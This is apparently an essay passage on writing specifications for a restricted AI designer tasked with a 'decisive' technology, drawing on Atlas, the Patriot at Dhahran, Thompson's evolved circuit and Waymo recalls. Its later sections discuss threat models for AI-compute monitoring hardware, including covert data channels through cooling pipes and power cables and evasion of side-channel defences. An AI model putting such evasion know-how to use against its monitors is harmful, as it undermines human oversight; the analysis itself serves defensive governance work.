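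The tolerance was strict because early atomic bombs were too weak to destroy a target unless they landed close to it. Gainor (2011), in *The United States Air Force and the Emergence of the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile*, quotes later testimony by Bernard Schriever, the general who ran the programme, who estimated that a missile designed in 1951 would have weighed a million pounds and needed seven engines. The Atlas that flew weighed a quarter of that and had three. In 1953 the Air Force was still planning for an operational missile in 1965.

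Then the bomb changed. In November 1952 the United States exploded its first thermonuclear device, which weighed 82 tons, too heavy for any missile. The following March the mathematician John von Neumann and the physicist Edward Teller told the Air Force's scientific advisers that by 1960 a bomb weighing less than a ton could explode with the force of a megaton of TNT. That was about fifty times the power of the warhead originally intended for Atlas. Schriever, then a colonel, had come to the meeting to discuss a bomber. He visited von Neumann at Princeton in May to make sure he had understood, and then alerted Trevor Gardner, who oversaw research for the Secretary of the Air Force.

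Gardner set up a committee, code-named Tea Pot, under von Neumann. The RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, studied the same question in parallel. The two groups reported within two days of each other.

| | Warhead weight | Permitted error |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force requirement, January 1951 | 8,000 pounds | 1,500 feet |
| RAND report, 8 February 1954 | 1,500 pounds | 3,000 feet |
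| Tea Pot report, 10 February 1954 | 1,500 pounds | 2 to 3 nautical miles (about 12,000 to 18,000 feet) |

RAND calculated that the lighter warhead would allow a missile 40% smaller. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ten Crucial Years’ Highlights of the USAF Missile Program* (1964) summarises the Tea Pot finding that the Air Force could have a first capability in five to six years if it found the money and management and relaxed the performance requirements. Gainor gives six to eight years. On 19 March the Secretary of the Air Force ordered the missile built.

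The committee relaxed the tolerance based on a forecast. The lighter kind of bomb was first tested on 1 March 1954, nineteen days after the committee's report. Kistiakowsky, a chemist who had sat on the committee, later wrote in *Memorandum From Kistiakowsky to Killian* that light megaton warheads had been "predicted but doubted four years ago".

New knowledge about warheads also changed which technology took priority. The committee ranked Atlas above two winged missiles, Snark and Navaho. It proposed simplifying Snark and continuing Navaho mainly for its rocket engine. Another obstacle was the heating of warheads as they passed through the atmosphere. Engineers had expected sharply pointed warheads to heat less, but the points melted in tests. In 1952 Harvey Allen, an engineer at a government aeronautics laboratory, worked out that a blunt nose would throw much of the heat into the surrounding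 air. A specification that required a slender nose would have ruled out this solution.

Historians disagree about how much the warhead mattered. Edmund Beard called it a "false issue" because fairly light atomic bombs already looked feasible in 1948, and he blamed the delay on resistance within the Air Force. Gainor replies that Beard considers the weight of the new bombs but neglects their power, which allowed the missile to be less accurate. U.S. Space Force history also credits a "thermonuclear breakthrough". Gainor has the stronger argument about the accuracy requirement, but Beard's account is still a warning that people can hide their opposition to a project behind a demanding requirement. An engineer who sees only the required number cannot tell whether anybody needs it.

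The two reports of February 1954 are a bigger problem for the proposal than the historians' quarrel. RAND and the committee both expected a 1,500-pound thermonuclear warhead, but the miss distances they would accept differed by a factor of four to six. The acceptable distance depends on the intended target. RAND's *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* develops ways to protect American bombers from missile attack, and notes that these methods do not suit whole cities, where defenders probably cannot take advantage of a large miss distance at a reasonable cost. A missile that misses by miles may therefore be good enough against a city but poor against a well-protected base. Officials who accepted the looser figure were making a decision about strategy, whether or not they saw it that way.

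The engineers did better than the committee had required. According to an official history published by the U.S. Department of Defense, Atlas was considerably more accurate in its 1959 test flights than the one nautical mile its builders had expected. The planners were right to go ahead without demanding that accuracy in advance.

### Choosing from trade-off curves

Someone who wants to keep choice separate from engineering could accept all of this and ask the designer for a range of designs. Suppose people want to minimize several quantities, such as weight, error and cost. One design dominates another if it is no worse on any of them and better on at least one. The designs that no other design dominates form a trade-off curve, or a surface if there are more than two quantities. The designer returns the curve, and people pick a point on it without telling the designer why.

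This is roughly how the Atlas decision went. Physicists forecast what warheads would weigh, engineers worked out what that meant for the missile, and officials and their advisers decided how accurate it had to be. The designer of a guidance system did not need to know which cities or bases were the intended targets.

But somebody has to decide which curves to ask for. If the Air Force had asked its guidance engineers in 1951 how the error would vary with the weight of the equipment, it could have had an accurate answer and learned little from it, because the warhead's power was a fixed input. That power mattered most, but it was the concern of a different and highly secret programme. The missile planners learned about it because von Neumann advised both sides and Schriever happened to be in the room. To choose the right curves, people need to know which quantities affect the outcome they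 want and which of those engineers might be able to change, and hardly anybody knows both.

A restricted designer could help with the second part by reporting, for each limit in the specification, how much easier the task would become if people relaxed it. If V(t) is the weight of the lightest missile whose error is no more than t feet, the designer would report −dV/dt, the weight saved per extra foot of permitted error, which economists call a shadow price. A designer can calculate this without any knowledge of people. In 1951, a high shadow price on accuracy might have led somebody to ask why the permitted error was 1,500 feet.

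Shadow prices describe only small changes, whereas the committee's upper figure was twelve times the original. They also cover only the limits that people have already written down, so someone who had not thought of the shape as a choice could never have got the idea of a blunt nose from them. People could ask about every combination at once, but six quantities with ten possible values each make a million combinations, each of which might have different political consequences. They would have to narrow the list by judgement or get help from an AI that understands strategy.

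Trade-off curves support a weaker version of the first premise. People do not have to know the tolerances in advance, or even which of several machines they will end up with, if they can name the quantities that matter and keep revising their choice. The Air Force took three years to revise its choice, and it already knew from its bombers what the missile was for. People who had only months, and whose hardware had no predecessor, would find this much harder.

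### What it would take to build these things

Better estimates of difficulty would help people choose a technology, but very few exist. Epoch AI argues in a July 2026 essay that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but very little about how difficult particular technologies are to develop. The essay quotes a forecast by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra that a population of superhuman AI agents would probably invent molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel near the speed of light within a year or two. Epoch AI finds it plausible that AIs could far surpass human experts soon after they automate AI research, but whether enough expert labour would then produce such machines in a couple of years is a separate question.

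The essay proposes that researchers choose a technology, define it concretely, state their assumptions about the AI, and estimate how long the AI would take or what resources it would need. The assumptions might include how many AIs there are, how fast they run and what physical equipment they control. Epoch AI found only one public example of such an estimate. Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system that an economy with abundant robot labour could build, and calculated that the system could double in size in a matter of weeks.

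Researchers have long studied whether physics permits particular technologies. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, for instance, used a published design for self-copying space probes to argue that humanity could start colonising the reachable universe within decades. Epoch AI wants similar studies that also vary the assumptions about AI. It concedes that its successful cases, the rockets and satellites, are hand-picked and that a full list of failures might be much less encouraging.

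The essay answers the objection that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do by setting a lower bound on what it could do. If a billion AIs as good as top human experts could develop nanotechnology in a few years, a billion smarter ones surely could too. If the human-level AIs could not, people would at least learn what the disagreement depends on.

People could do this work now, without building anything dangerous, and it might rule out some candidates. If molecular machines turned out to need ten years of laboratory experiments however many AIs worked on them, they would be no use in a two-year window. The method cannot show that a machine would be decisive, because it begins after somebody has picked one. But it would force anyone proposing a candidate to define it well enough for others to argue about whether it would be decisive.

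### Alignment research instead of hardware

Some researchers would rather use AI for alignment research, as Ngo suggested in the first conversation, than look for a decisive technology. Their main argument is that the AI could be less capable. To be useful, it would only have to do better than the alignment research people have managed so far, and an AI of about human ability that works quickly might do that. An AI that invents molecular machines would have to be far better than any human engineer. These researchers think the weaker AI is safer even though it knows about people, because the difference in ability matters more than anything developers could gain by keeping a stronger AI from learning about them. The argument assumes that the kinds of research that are hard for people will also be hard for AI.

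Supporters also point out that a project to build overwhelming physical power would be extremely provocative. And nobody would have to guess in advance which machine could save the world.

Yudkowsky objects that such work makes an AI think about AI design and human minds. Another difficulty is that a careless developer can ignore a method for building safe AI, so the method's supporters still have to explain how everyone would come to use it. If they propose regulation backed by limits on computing power, they may need the verification hardware after all, though ordinary engineers might be able to design it.

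The choice between the two plans depends largely on how much more capable an AI must be to invent decisive hardware than to do useful alignment research. If the gap is small, the benefit of the restricted designer's ignorance of people could outweigh the risk from its extra capability. The kind of estimates Epoch AI asks for would help measure this gap.

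## Deployment conditions

Whichever technology people choose, its specification has to include where they will make and use the hardware. *Deployment conditions* are the physical and organisational circumstances of manufacture, installation and use. They include temperature, dust, power supply, how long operators leave a machine running and who repairs it. People have to state all of these conditions correctly in W, the domain assumptions, and pass the physical ones on to the designer.

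### Closed and open settings

In a closed setting, the people who deploy a machine also control its surroundings. If they put a sealed machine in a guarded, air-conditioned building, they can promise the designer a temperature between 18 and 22 °C because they own the air conditioning. If the temperature leaves that range, they can repair the building.

In an open setting, people can't control the surroundings. A device that has to work anywhere will meet frost, salt spray, locked doors and curious children. Any assumptions about such a setting must already be true, because nobody can change the setting to fit them. Most machines work in settings between fully open and fully controlled. For example, a lift shaft keeps out the weather, but the lift still has to cope with its passengers.

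Yudkowsky's GPU-melting machines are about as far towards the open end as a device can be. He preferred another task because the full open world would make the AI so hard to align. The open world's many details also make the specification hard to write. Either people or the designer must think of each one.

### Why rulebooks grow

Yudkowsky gave a more general reason for expecting trouble in open settings. Ngo had suggested that an AI might aim at something like obedience as naturally as at an outcome in the world. Yudkowsky asked why, if so, a book of regulations is so much more unwieldy than a hunter-gatherer.

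In his explanation, the world is a complicated function from actions to the probabilities of outcomes. An outcome such as getting enough to eat may be easy to state, but the actions that produce it differ from place to place. A hunter-gatherer who moves to a new valley looks around and finds food there. A rulebook that did equally well would need an instruction for everything a person might observe, which would make it too large for anyone to manage. People write rulebooks anyway because they do not trust one another. If an official might reason dishonestly from a goal, the official's superiors do the reasoning themselves and hand over only the rules.

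The proposal works the same way. People write a specification that tells a machine how to respond to the signals it receives, because they do not want to give the designer the goal.

The number of rules needed depends on how the conditions interact. Suppose 20 yes-or-no conditions affect a machine. If the right response to each condition doesn't depend on the others, 20 rules are enough. If the right response depends on the whole combination, there are more than a million cases. Real settings lie between these extremes, and engineers often learn which combinations matter only when two sensible rules conflict.

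Cars run by Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, had one rule against getting in the way of buses and another that made them stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the rules did not conflict until a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on. The police issued 12 citations, and Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles. Neither rule was wrong, but a change in a different part of the software made them conflict.

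The investor Jaan Tallinn, who read the conversation as it happened, defended rules on other grounds. He wrote that an agent that follows rules is easier to predict, and that people are right to accept some loss of competence in return. That is a good argument for the proposal wherever a rulebook of manageable size still works.

Where it cannot, people could ask for a machine that observes and adapts on its own. The specification would be short again ("melt every GPU"), but the designer would have to build something close to an AI, and AI is one of the subjects Yudkowsky wanted to keep the designer from thinking about. The machine would then do the kind of reasoning that people did not trust the designer to do.

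A defender of the proposal can reply that a well-chosen device needs few rules because people have made its setting simple. The lift in the earlier example needs only a few because the shaft holds the car in place. This reply is good and suits the proposal, since people can build shafts without an AI. But the setting then has to stay simple for as long as the device is in use, and the people who run it may not know which simplifications it depends on.

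### The Patriot at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot missile battery protecting the nearby air base did not fire at the Scud. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, traced the failure to how the battery's computer kept time.

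The Patriot's designers meant it for Europe, where it would face Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 miles per hour. It would move often and run for only a few hours at each site to avoid detection. In Saudi Arabia, the batteries stayed in fixed positions and faced Scuds, which fly at about 3,750 miles per hour.

Once a Patriot's radar has detected a missile, the computer predicts where the missile will be next and searches only a limited area around that point, called the range gate. The prediction depends on the missile's speed and the time of the last detection. The computer counted time in tenths of a second from when the crew switched it on. It converted this count for the calculation with only 24 bits of precision, losing a tiny fraction each time. The loss grew with the count, so it was larger the longer the battery had been running.

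| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours the missile was outside the gate. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100.

The shift is proportional to both the running time and the target's speed. For the use its designers had in mind, say four hours against an aircraft at 1,500 miles per hour, the shift would have been about 11 metres, which would hardly have mattered. At Dhahran the running time was 25 times as long and the target was 2.5 times as fast, so the shift was about 60 times as large.

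The crew could have set the clock back to zero by restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds, but nobody told them how often to do it. On 11 February the Army's Patriot office received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. The officials assumed that other users did not run their batteries for that long. They corrected the software but never worked out when the system would fail, although scaling up the Israeli figure puts the shift at 50%, the point of failure, after 20 hours. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

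A restricted designer could have prevented some of this. If people had asked it for a system that runs for a few hours, it could have reported that the design would lose fast targets after 20 hours, without knowing anything about crews or wars. People could reasonably demand such a figure for every condition in the specification. But somebody still has to compare the figure with what users do. The Army had the data for that comparison two weeks before the attack, but its officials relied on an assumption about the crews instead.

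### Thompson's circuit

At Dhahran, people broke a condition that had been written down. A design can also depend on conditions that nobody has thought to write down. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a circuit designed by trial and selection, which used no knowledge of electronics.

Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used a chip whose cells a computer can rewire. He wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, outputting 5 volts for one and 0 for the other. It had to fit in a corner of 10 by 10 cells and use no clock or outside components. Many people thought the task impossible. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times too fast to time the tones directly.

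His program started with 50 random circuits. It loaded each onto the real chip, played it ten half-second tones and scored it by the difference in average output voltage. It then bred the next 50, mostly from the better scorers, with random changes. The last faults disappeared after about 4,100 generations. The full run of 5,000 took two to three weeks.

Thompson then froze cells one at a time to find out which ones mattered. Only 32 did, and some of those had no path of connections to the circuit's output. One sent its output nowhere, yet the circuit worked badly when he froze it. He suggested that such cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields, but he did not establish which.

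The circuit worked perfectly over the 10 °C temperature range the chip had gone through during the run. It began to make errors when the experimenter warmed the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, or let it cool to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening. When he moved the best circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%.

The scoring rule was effectively the whole specification, and it didn't cover the temperature or the chip, so the circuits could depend on both. An AI that understood engineering would probably avoid relying on the quirks of a single chip, but people would still have to tell it which conditions would vary.

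Thompson proposed to score each circuit on its performance across about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. He did not promise success, since no test can cover every combination. But the move across the chip gave him some reason for hope, because another circuit in the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score in the new place, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

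People could also restrict what a designer may use. Human engineers divide a circuit into parts and limit how the parts affect one another, because otherwise they could not understand it. If people required an AI to use separate modules and only a listed set of physical effects, they would have fewer conditions to write down. The design would be less efficient, since Thompson's circuit is so small because it had no such limits. For a decisive technology, that loss looks acceptable, provided that anyone can still build it under those restrictions.

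### Driverless cars and their permitted conditions

Driverless cars are a good current test of whether people can write down the conditions of an open setting, because regulators require companies to do so. These conditions are called an *operational design domain*. California's rules define it as the domain in which a system "is designed to properly operate", including the area, type of road, speeds, weather, time of day and any other constraints.

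Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026), about two pages long, covers every type of road within a mapped area, including freeways, at every speed limit and at any hour. It includes all rain and fog and excludes only widespread snow or ice on the road. Waymo may tighten these limits at any time, and a car outside them should be able to reach a state of minimal risk on its own. The statement does not mention roadworks or police officers directing traffic.

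Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Trouble with roadworks began the following April, when six cars in Phoenix drove past signs that marked ramps as closed. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was going on. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says the software may have failed to recognise the roadworks or given more weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo took its cars off freeways, recalled 3,871 of them and installed new software by the end of June. Public freeway rides resumed in Phoenix on 29 July, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

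The repair did not solve the problem. On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to get round highway patrol cars holding back traffic on Highway 280, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from every freeway in the state. The department noted that the Burlingame incident happened despite earlier restrictions and corrections, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Waymo then suspended freeway driving in its other cities.

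Two more recalls followed, one for closed lanes and one for cars that failed to obey people directing traffic by hand, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Each covered all 4,488 vehicles. The closed-lane recall listed eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none involving a collision or injury. Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that at the end of November Waymo had no final remedy for the closed-lane problem except to stay off freeways.

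Excluding freeways with roadworks from the permitted conditions would not have solved the problem, because a car can respect that limit only if it recognises roadworks, which these cars failed to do. A condition is useful to a machine when the machine can detect it or when someone else supplies the information. Waymo can load planned closures into its maps, but it can't do that for a police officer's decision to slow the traffic a minute before the car arrives. Rain raises a similar difficulty. The permitted conditions include all rain, but in May 2026 Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because, in the words of NHTSA (2026), the federal road safety regulator, the software might let a car slow down and then "drive into standing water".

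Waymo's current remedy is to keep its cars off freeways, which makes their setting more closed. This works because a car can tell from a map whether it is on a freeway. A taxi company can stay in business without serving every road, but a machine that has to reach every large computer in the world cannot leave out the difficult ones.

These failures are a small part of Waymo's record. The company says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, so machines can evidently cope with much of an open setting. But they do this by predicting what other road users intend. A restricted AI that had not been allowed to learn about people would have trouble designing a machine with that ability.

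### Why manufacture belongs in the specification

A design is useless until somebody builds it, so people have to describe the factory as well as where the product will be used. For molecular machines, the factory may be harder to describe.

One suggestion in online discussions of Yudkowsky's views is a narrow AI that predicts very accurately how atoms behave. People would arrange atoms on a screen, and the AI would make small adjustments to improve a gear or a logic gate. It would have hardly any information about humans. The first product would be a tiny robotic arm, controlled by an ordinary computer, that could assemble other parts. A critic answered that people already have some blueprints for machines of this size and that the unsolved problem is how to assemble them. The suggestion is vague about assembly, proposing that people might make the first arm with a scanning tunnelling microscope,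 which can move single atoms, or out of specially designed proteins.

A related dispute is whether an AI could design such machines without repeated experiments. The sceptic in one long exchange argued that the necessary data does not exist yet. A designer of new molecular machinery would have to make those particular molecules and measure them, just as physicists needed accelerators to learn how matter behaves at high energies. Programs that predict the shapes of proteins don't settle the matter, because a protein's shape does not fully show what it does and all proteins consist of the same few building blocks.

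The optimist replied that the AI can choose what to build, so it does not have to predict every molecule, only to find one design whose parts are all predictable. Engineers already work around things they cannot predict, such as the turbulence inside a water pipe, which stays within bounds so the tap still runs. The sceptic accepted the example but pointed out that engineers found reliable designs for things like transistors through a great deal of experiment. The optimist also thought that a plan might have its experiments built in, so that nobody would need to send results back to the AI and wait, but put the chance that a superintelligence could succeed without prior experiments at only a little better than even.

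Those odds are high enough to be a concern if the AI is hostile, but people who need the machines to work can't rely on them. Anyone writing a specification should therefore side with the sceptic and allow for experiments. Thompson's result also supports this, because his circuit used effects that a simulation of ideal logic gates would have left out. A molecular machine designed in a simulator could not come to depend on effects the simulator omits, but those effects could still stop it working.

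The specification would then have to list the materials and their purity, the factory equipment and its errors, and the number of trial batches the designer may request. If each round of experiments took a week and the design needed 50 rounds, the experiments would take nearly half of the longest window that Yudkowsky described to Ngo.

A factory is a closed setting, so people can list most of the conditions of manufacture. Machines that copy themselves in the open air are an exception, because every generation after the first is made from whatever materials, and at whatever temperatures, the previous one encountered. Their conditions of manufacture are as hard to list as their conditions of use.

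### What people can repair in stages

Engineers seldom get all the conditions right in advance. They deploy a few machines, see what goes wrong and correct it before they deploy more. Waymo's engineers identified the school-bus fault in October 2025, while studying why its cars were passing stopped buses more often than before, and the company began to install a correction on 5 November. Its June repair for roadworks failed, but the company and the regulator discovered this and withdrew the cars from freeways before anyone was hurt.

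Learning from use works only if somebody records the failures and the correction arrives before the next serious one. US commanders in the Gulf chose not to attach data recorders to their Patriots because they feared the recorders would shut the system down. The Israelis did attach them, and supplied the evidence of the clock error. The Army was able to learn, since it changed the Patriot's software six times during the conflict, but the correction for the clock error reached Dhahran ten days after its release.

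A single decisive use leaves much less room for trial and correction. Opponents who noticed a failed attempt could deliberately change the conditions so that the builders' lessons from it no longer applied. Machines released into the open air are also hard to recall for software updates.

Small trials miss rare conditions. Suppose that one data centre in a thousand has some feature that stops the machine from working. A secret trial at 100 data centres has about a 90% chance of missing it. If the full deployment covers 100,000, about 100 will have the feature and survive, which might be enough to train a dangerous AI.

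People can rehearse some of the work in closed settings. They could build a copy of a data centre, vary its temperature, layout and equipment as Thompson wanted to vary his chips, and release the machine there. A rehearsal covers only the variations people think of, but it would have caught the Patriot's clock error. The Army ran such an endurance test after the war.

Deployment conditions are also a reason to prefer some candidates to others. An emulated brain runs on a computer in a building that its operators control. Hardware that verifies limits on AI chips would sit in data centres with steady power and cooling, and governments could install it a few sites at a time and replace the units that fail. Both are much easier to specify than a machine that flies through the open air in search of chips. But the owner of a data centre controls its temperature, power and physical access, and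 may want the verification hardware to fail.

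## Adversaries who respond

A data centre owner who wants a monitoring device to fail can study it, find the conditions it handles worst and create them, whereas a natural hazard such as frost does not respond to a machine's weaknesses. Suppose a device fails in one of every thousand combinations of temperature, voltage and timing. If the combinations come up by chance, it works 99.9% of the time, which would satisfy most operators. But an owner who can find and reproduce a bad combination can make the device fail at will.

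Adversaries also make the domain assumptions, W, harder to write. Deploying the hardware doesn't change the weather much, but it does change how adversaries behave. For example, the owners move their chips underground once the first ones melt. Their response also depends on the design. If the machine searches for heat, owners might cool their chips, and if it searches for circuit patterns, they might change the circuits. People therefore can't finish W until they have a design, but the designer needs a specification that rests on W before starting.

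Engineers avoid this circularity by writing a *threat model*, a statement of what they assume an adversary knows, has and can do. It doesn't predict how the adversary will use those powers, so it can stay true whichever design people deploy. The designer does not need to know who the adversary is or what they want. People can put a threat model into a specification as a list of attacks, a limit on the adversary's powers or a rule about costs.

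### A list of attacks

The simplest method is to list the attacks people expect and require the hardware to withstand each one. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) does this for spies who read a computer's electromagnetic emissions. It requires enclosures around the systems that handle the most sensitive AI models. The enclosures must weaken emissions by 100 decibels at frequencies from 1 kHz to 10 GHz, which leaves one ten-billionth of the signal's power. An engineer could build and test such an enclosure without knowing anything about espionage.

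The division between choice and engineering works as intended here, because someone who knows about spies set a numerical requirement that someone who knows about metal can meet.

Adversaries can read the list and choose a method it doesn't cover. For example, an enclosure that blocks radio waves may do little to block sound. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers sent 17 megabits per second through 6 centimetres of steel as vibrations. Signals can also leave through power cables and cooling water.

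A list can also leave out the strongest attacker. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) says that FIPS 140-3, the American standard for tamper-resistant cryptographic hardware, was not explicitly written with hostile states in mind. A device could pass every test in the standard and still be vulnerable to the governments that an AI treaty would bind.

Lists are still useful because they block the easy attacks, which most attackers try first. People can also add to a list each time somebody finds a new attack, if the device stays in service long enough for them to learn. For hardware that has to work the first time, the list would have to be complete from the start.

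### A limit on the adversary's powers

For decades, cryptographers have mostly specified what an attacker has and required that nothing the attacker does with it will work, instead of relying on lists of attacks. A digital signature scheme, for example, lets a device check who wrote a message. It counts as secure if no attacker who runs at most *t* steps of computation and sees at most *q* genuine signatures can forge a new one with probability above *ε*. The definition covers attacks that nobody has thought of, as long as they stay within *t* and *q*.

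For hardware, people can state the same idea as a min-max problem:

minimise over designs *x* the maximum over attacks *a* of L(*x*, *a*)

L(*x*, *a*) is the loss when people deploy design *x* and the adversary chooses attack *a*. The designer looks for the design with the smallest worst-case loss. The formula assumes that the adversary sees the design before choosing an attack. People specify the permitted attacks and the loss function, and the designer can do the rest as a calculation about physical systems.

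Suppose a data centre's owner wants to smuggle data past a monitor and can use radio, the power cable or a cooling pipe. The designer can choose from three enclosures, which let through the following amounts in kilobits per second (the figures are invented).

| Enclosure | Radio | Power cable | Cooling pipe | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 60 | 21 | 60 |
| B | 10 | 12 | 14 | 12 | 14 |
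| C | 2 | 3 | 22 | 9 | 22 |

The min-max choice is B, because the owner can't get more than 14 from it. C would be the best choice, with an average of 9, if leaks happened by accident and were equally likely on each route, but an owner who has studied C will use the cooling pipe and get 22.

The answer depends on the owner using only one route at a time. If the owner can use all three at once, B leaks 36 and C leaks 27, so C becomes the better choice again. The designer can't judge whether an owner would dare to install three hidden transmitters, because that is a question about people. People can decide it for the designer by writing "one route" or "all routes" into the set of attacks.

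MIRI applies this method to real data centres and assumes almost nothing about the adversary. The owner in its threat model is a state that may use any physically possible channel and may hide equipment where a trained inspector would miss it. The only firm limit on the owner is physics. By a theorem of information theory, the data rate of a channel is at most

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

where B is the width of the frequency band and S/N is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. The defenders can weaken the signal with metal sheets and add noise with a jammer. To hold a band 1 GHz wide to 1 kilobit per second, they have to make the signal about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. That is a tolerance, and a restricted designer could work to it.

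Somebody also has to decide how much leakage is harmless. MIRI proposes tolerating a few kilobits per second. At 5 kilobits per second, an owner would need more than three years to smuggle out a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, but only about 19 days for a model with one billion. If small models became dangerous, an enclosure could meet its specification and still leak too much.

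The maximum in the formula requires the designer to find the worst attack, so it has to search for ways to defeat its own hardware. This is awkward for the proposal because the search makes the designer skilled at sabotage, even if it has no idea who would attack or why.

### When the limits fail

An adversary can do things that a security definition does not account for. The signature definition assumes an attacker who sees messages and signatures. A real attacker may also measure how much power the chip draws while it signs, and can sometimes work out the secret key from that. This is a *side channel*, a way for information to leave a device through something its designers did not treat as an output. The mathematical guarantee still holds, but it only covers attackers limited to what the definition allows.

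Careful designers publish the limits of their guarantees. *BARE-AI* (2026) describes monitors that detect attempts to corrupt a model by flipping bits in a chip's memory. Its guarantee does not cover attackers who have taken over the chip's trusted firmware, faults planted during manufacture, or physical probing of the chip. These exclusions may be reasonable for a company worried about hackers, but they are the most worrying attacks if the adversary is a government that owns or makes the chips.

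The assumptions behind a guarantee can also be false. Most guarantees in cryptography rest on an unproved assumption that some mathematical problem is too hard to solve in a reasonable time. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's newer standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

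The statement says that the weaknesses are in the mathematics and "have always existed", so part of W was false from the beginning. Unlike the crews at Dhahran, nobody broke a condition, and no adversary changed the world in response to a device. Observation before deployment would not have revealed the problem, because the people best qualified to find it had missed it for years.

Hardware makes such a failure harder to repair. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposed off-switch for AI chips that checks licences using signature circuits built into the silicon and keys fixed permanently at the factory. If that kind of signature turned out to be weak, no software update could replace it. A device that accepts updates has a related problem if it uses the same kind of signature to check that they are genuine. People could reduce the risk by requiring two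 signatures based on different mathematics, so that an attacker would have to break both.

Newer mathematics is not automatically safer. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that researchers had used an AI to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. No production system was affected. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought the timing was good because the world is now choosing new standards. He argued that schemes that survive attack by AI will deserve more confidence than the old ones did, unless AI undermines all the hard mathematical problems that cryptography relies on.

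Green is probably right about ordinary cryptography, which people can replace when it fails. But surviving an attack only shows that a scheme can withstand attackers as good as those who have tried. People would deploy a decisive technology while AI was improving quickly, so their adversaries might have better AI than anyone had used to test it.

### A rule about costs

The third method is to make defeating the hardware not worthwhile for an adversary, even if it is possible. The best-known version comes from missile defence. In 1983 President Reagan began a programme to develop defences against Soviet missiles. In a speech in February 1985, his arms control adviser, Paul Nitze, set out two conditions for deploying them. The defences had to be able to survive an attack, or the Soviet Union would be tempted to strike them first, and adding to them had to be cheaper than defeating them, or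 it would build more missiles. Congress put a version of both conditions into law later that year.

Nitze's second condition is about how an opponent responds, but people can turn it into a number for an engineer. Suppose that an extra warhead costs the opponent $20 million and that the defender wants at least a 90% chance of stopping it. If each interceptor hits with a probability of 70%, independently of the others, two of them stop the warhead 91% of the time. The defender's extra cost has to stay below the opponent's, so an interceptor must cost less than $10 million. If each one hits only half the time, the defender needs four, and the limit falls to $5 million. In general,

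*n* × *c* < *K*

where *K* is the cost of an extra warhead, *c* is the cost of an interceptor and *n* is the number of interceptors needed to reach the required probability. A designer could work on both price and accuracy without knowing that the Soviet Union existed.

The limit on an interceptor's cost depends on *K*, which the opponent partly controls. If the opponent can make a decoy for $1 million that the defender's sensors cannot distinguish from a warhead, the defender has to fire two interceptors at each decoy as well, so an interceptor must cost less than $500,000. The people who wrote the specification could have required sensors that recognise decoys, but only if somebody had thought about what the opponent would build.

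Costs also change with technology. In August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks. They said AI was making sophisticated attacks cheaper and available to more people (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). A cost estimate made before such a change can't be relied on as a limit. Cheaper engineering helps the defender too, and if AI halved the cost of both warheads and interceptors, Nitze's condition would still hold. The estimate fails when AI helps one side more than the other, and people would have to forecast which side would gain more from a machine they had not yet built.

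The rule is also hard to apply when an attack costs a lot to discover and little to repeat. Suppose a government spends $500 million to find a flaw in a security device. The flaw costs $500,000 per chip if the government has 1,000 chips to unlock, but only $500 per chip if it has a million. At that price, a device that was supposed to cost more to defeat than to install might no longer do so. Nitze could compare the cost of one more warhead with the cost of the interceptors needed to stop it, but once a software flaw has been found, attacking one more device costs close to nothing.

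### Tamper-resistant hardware for AI chips

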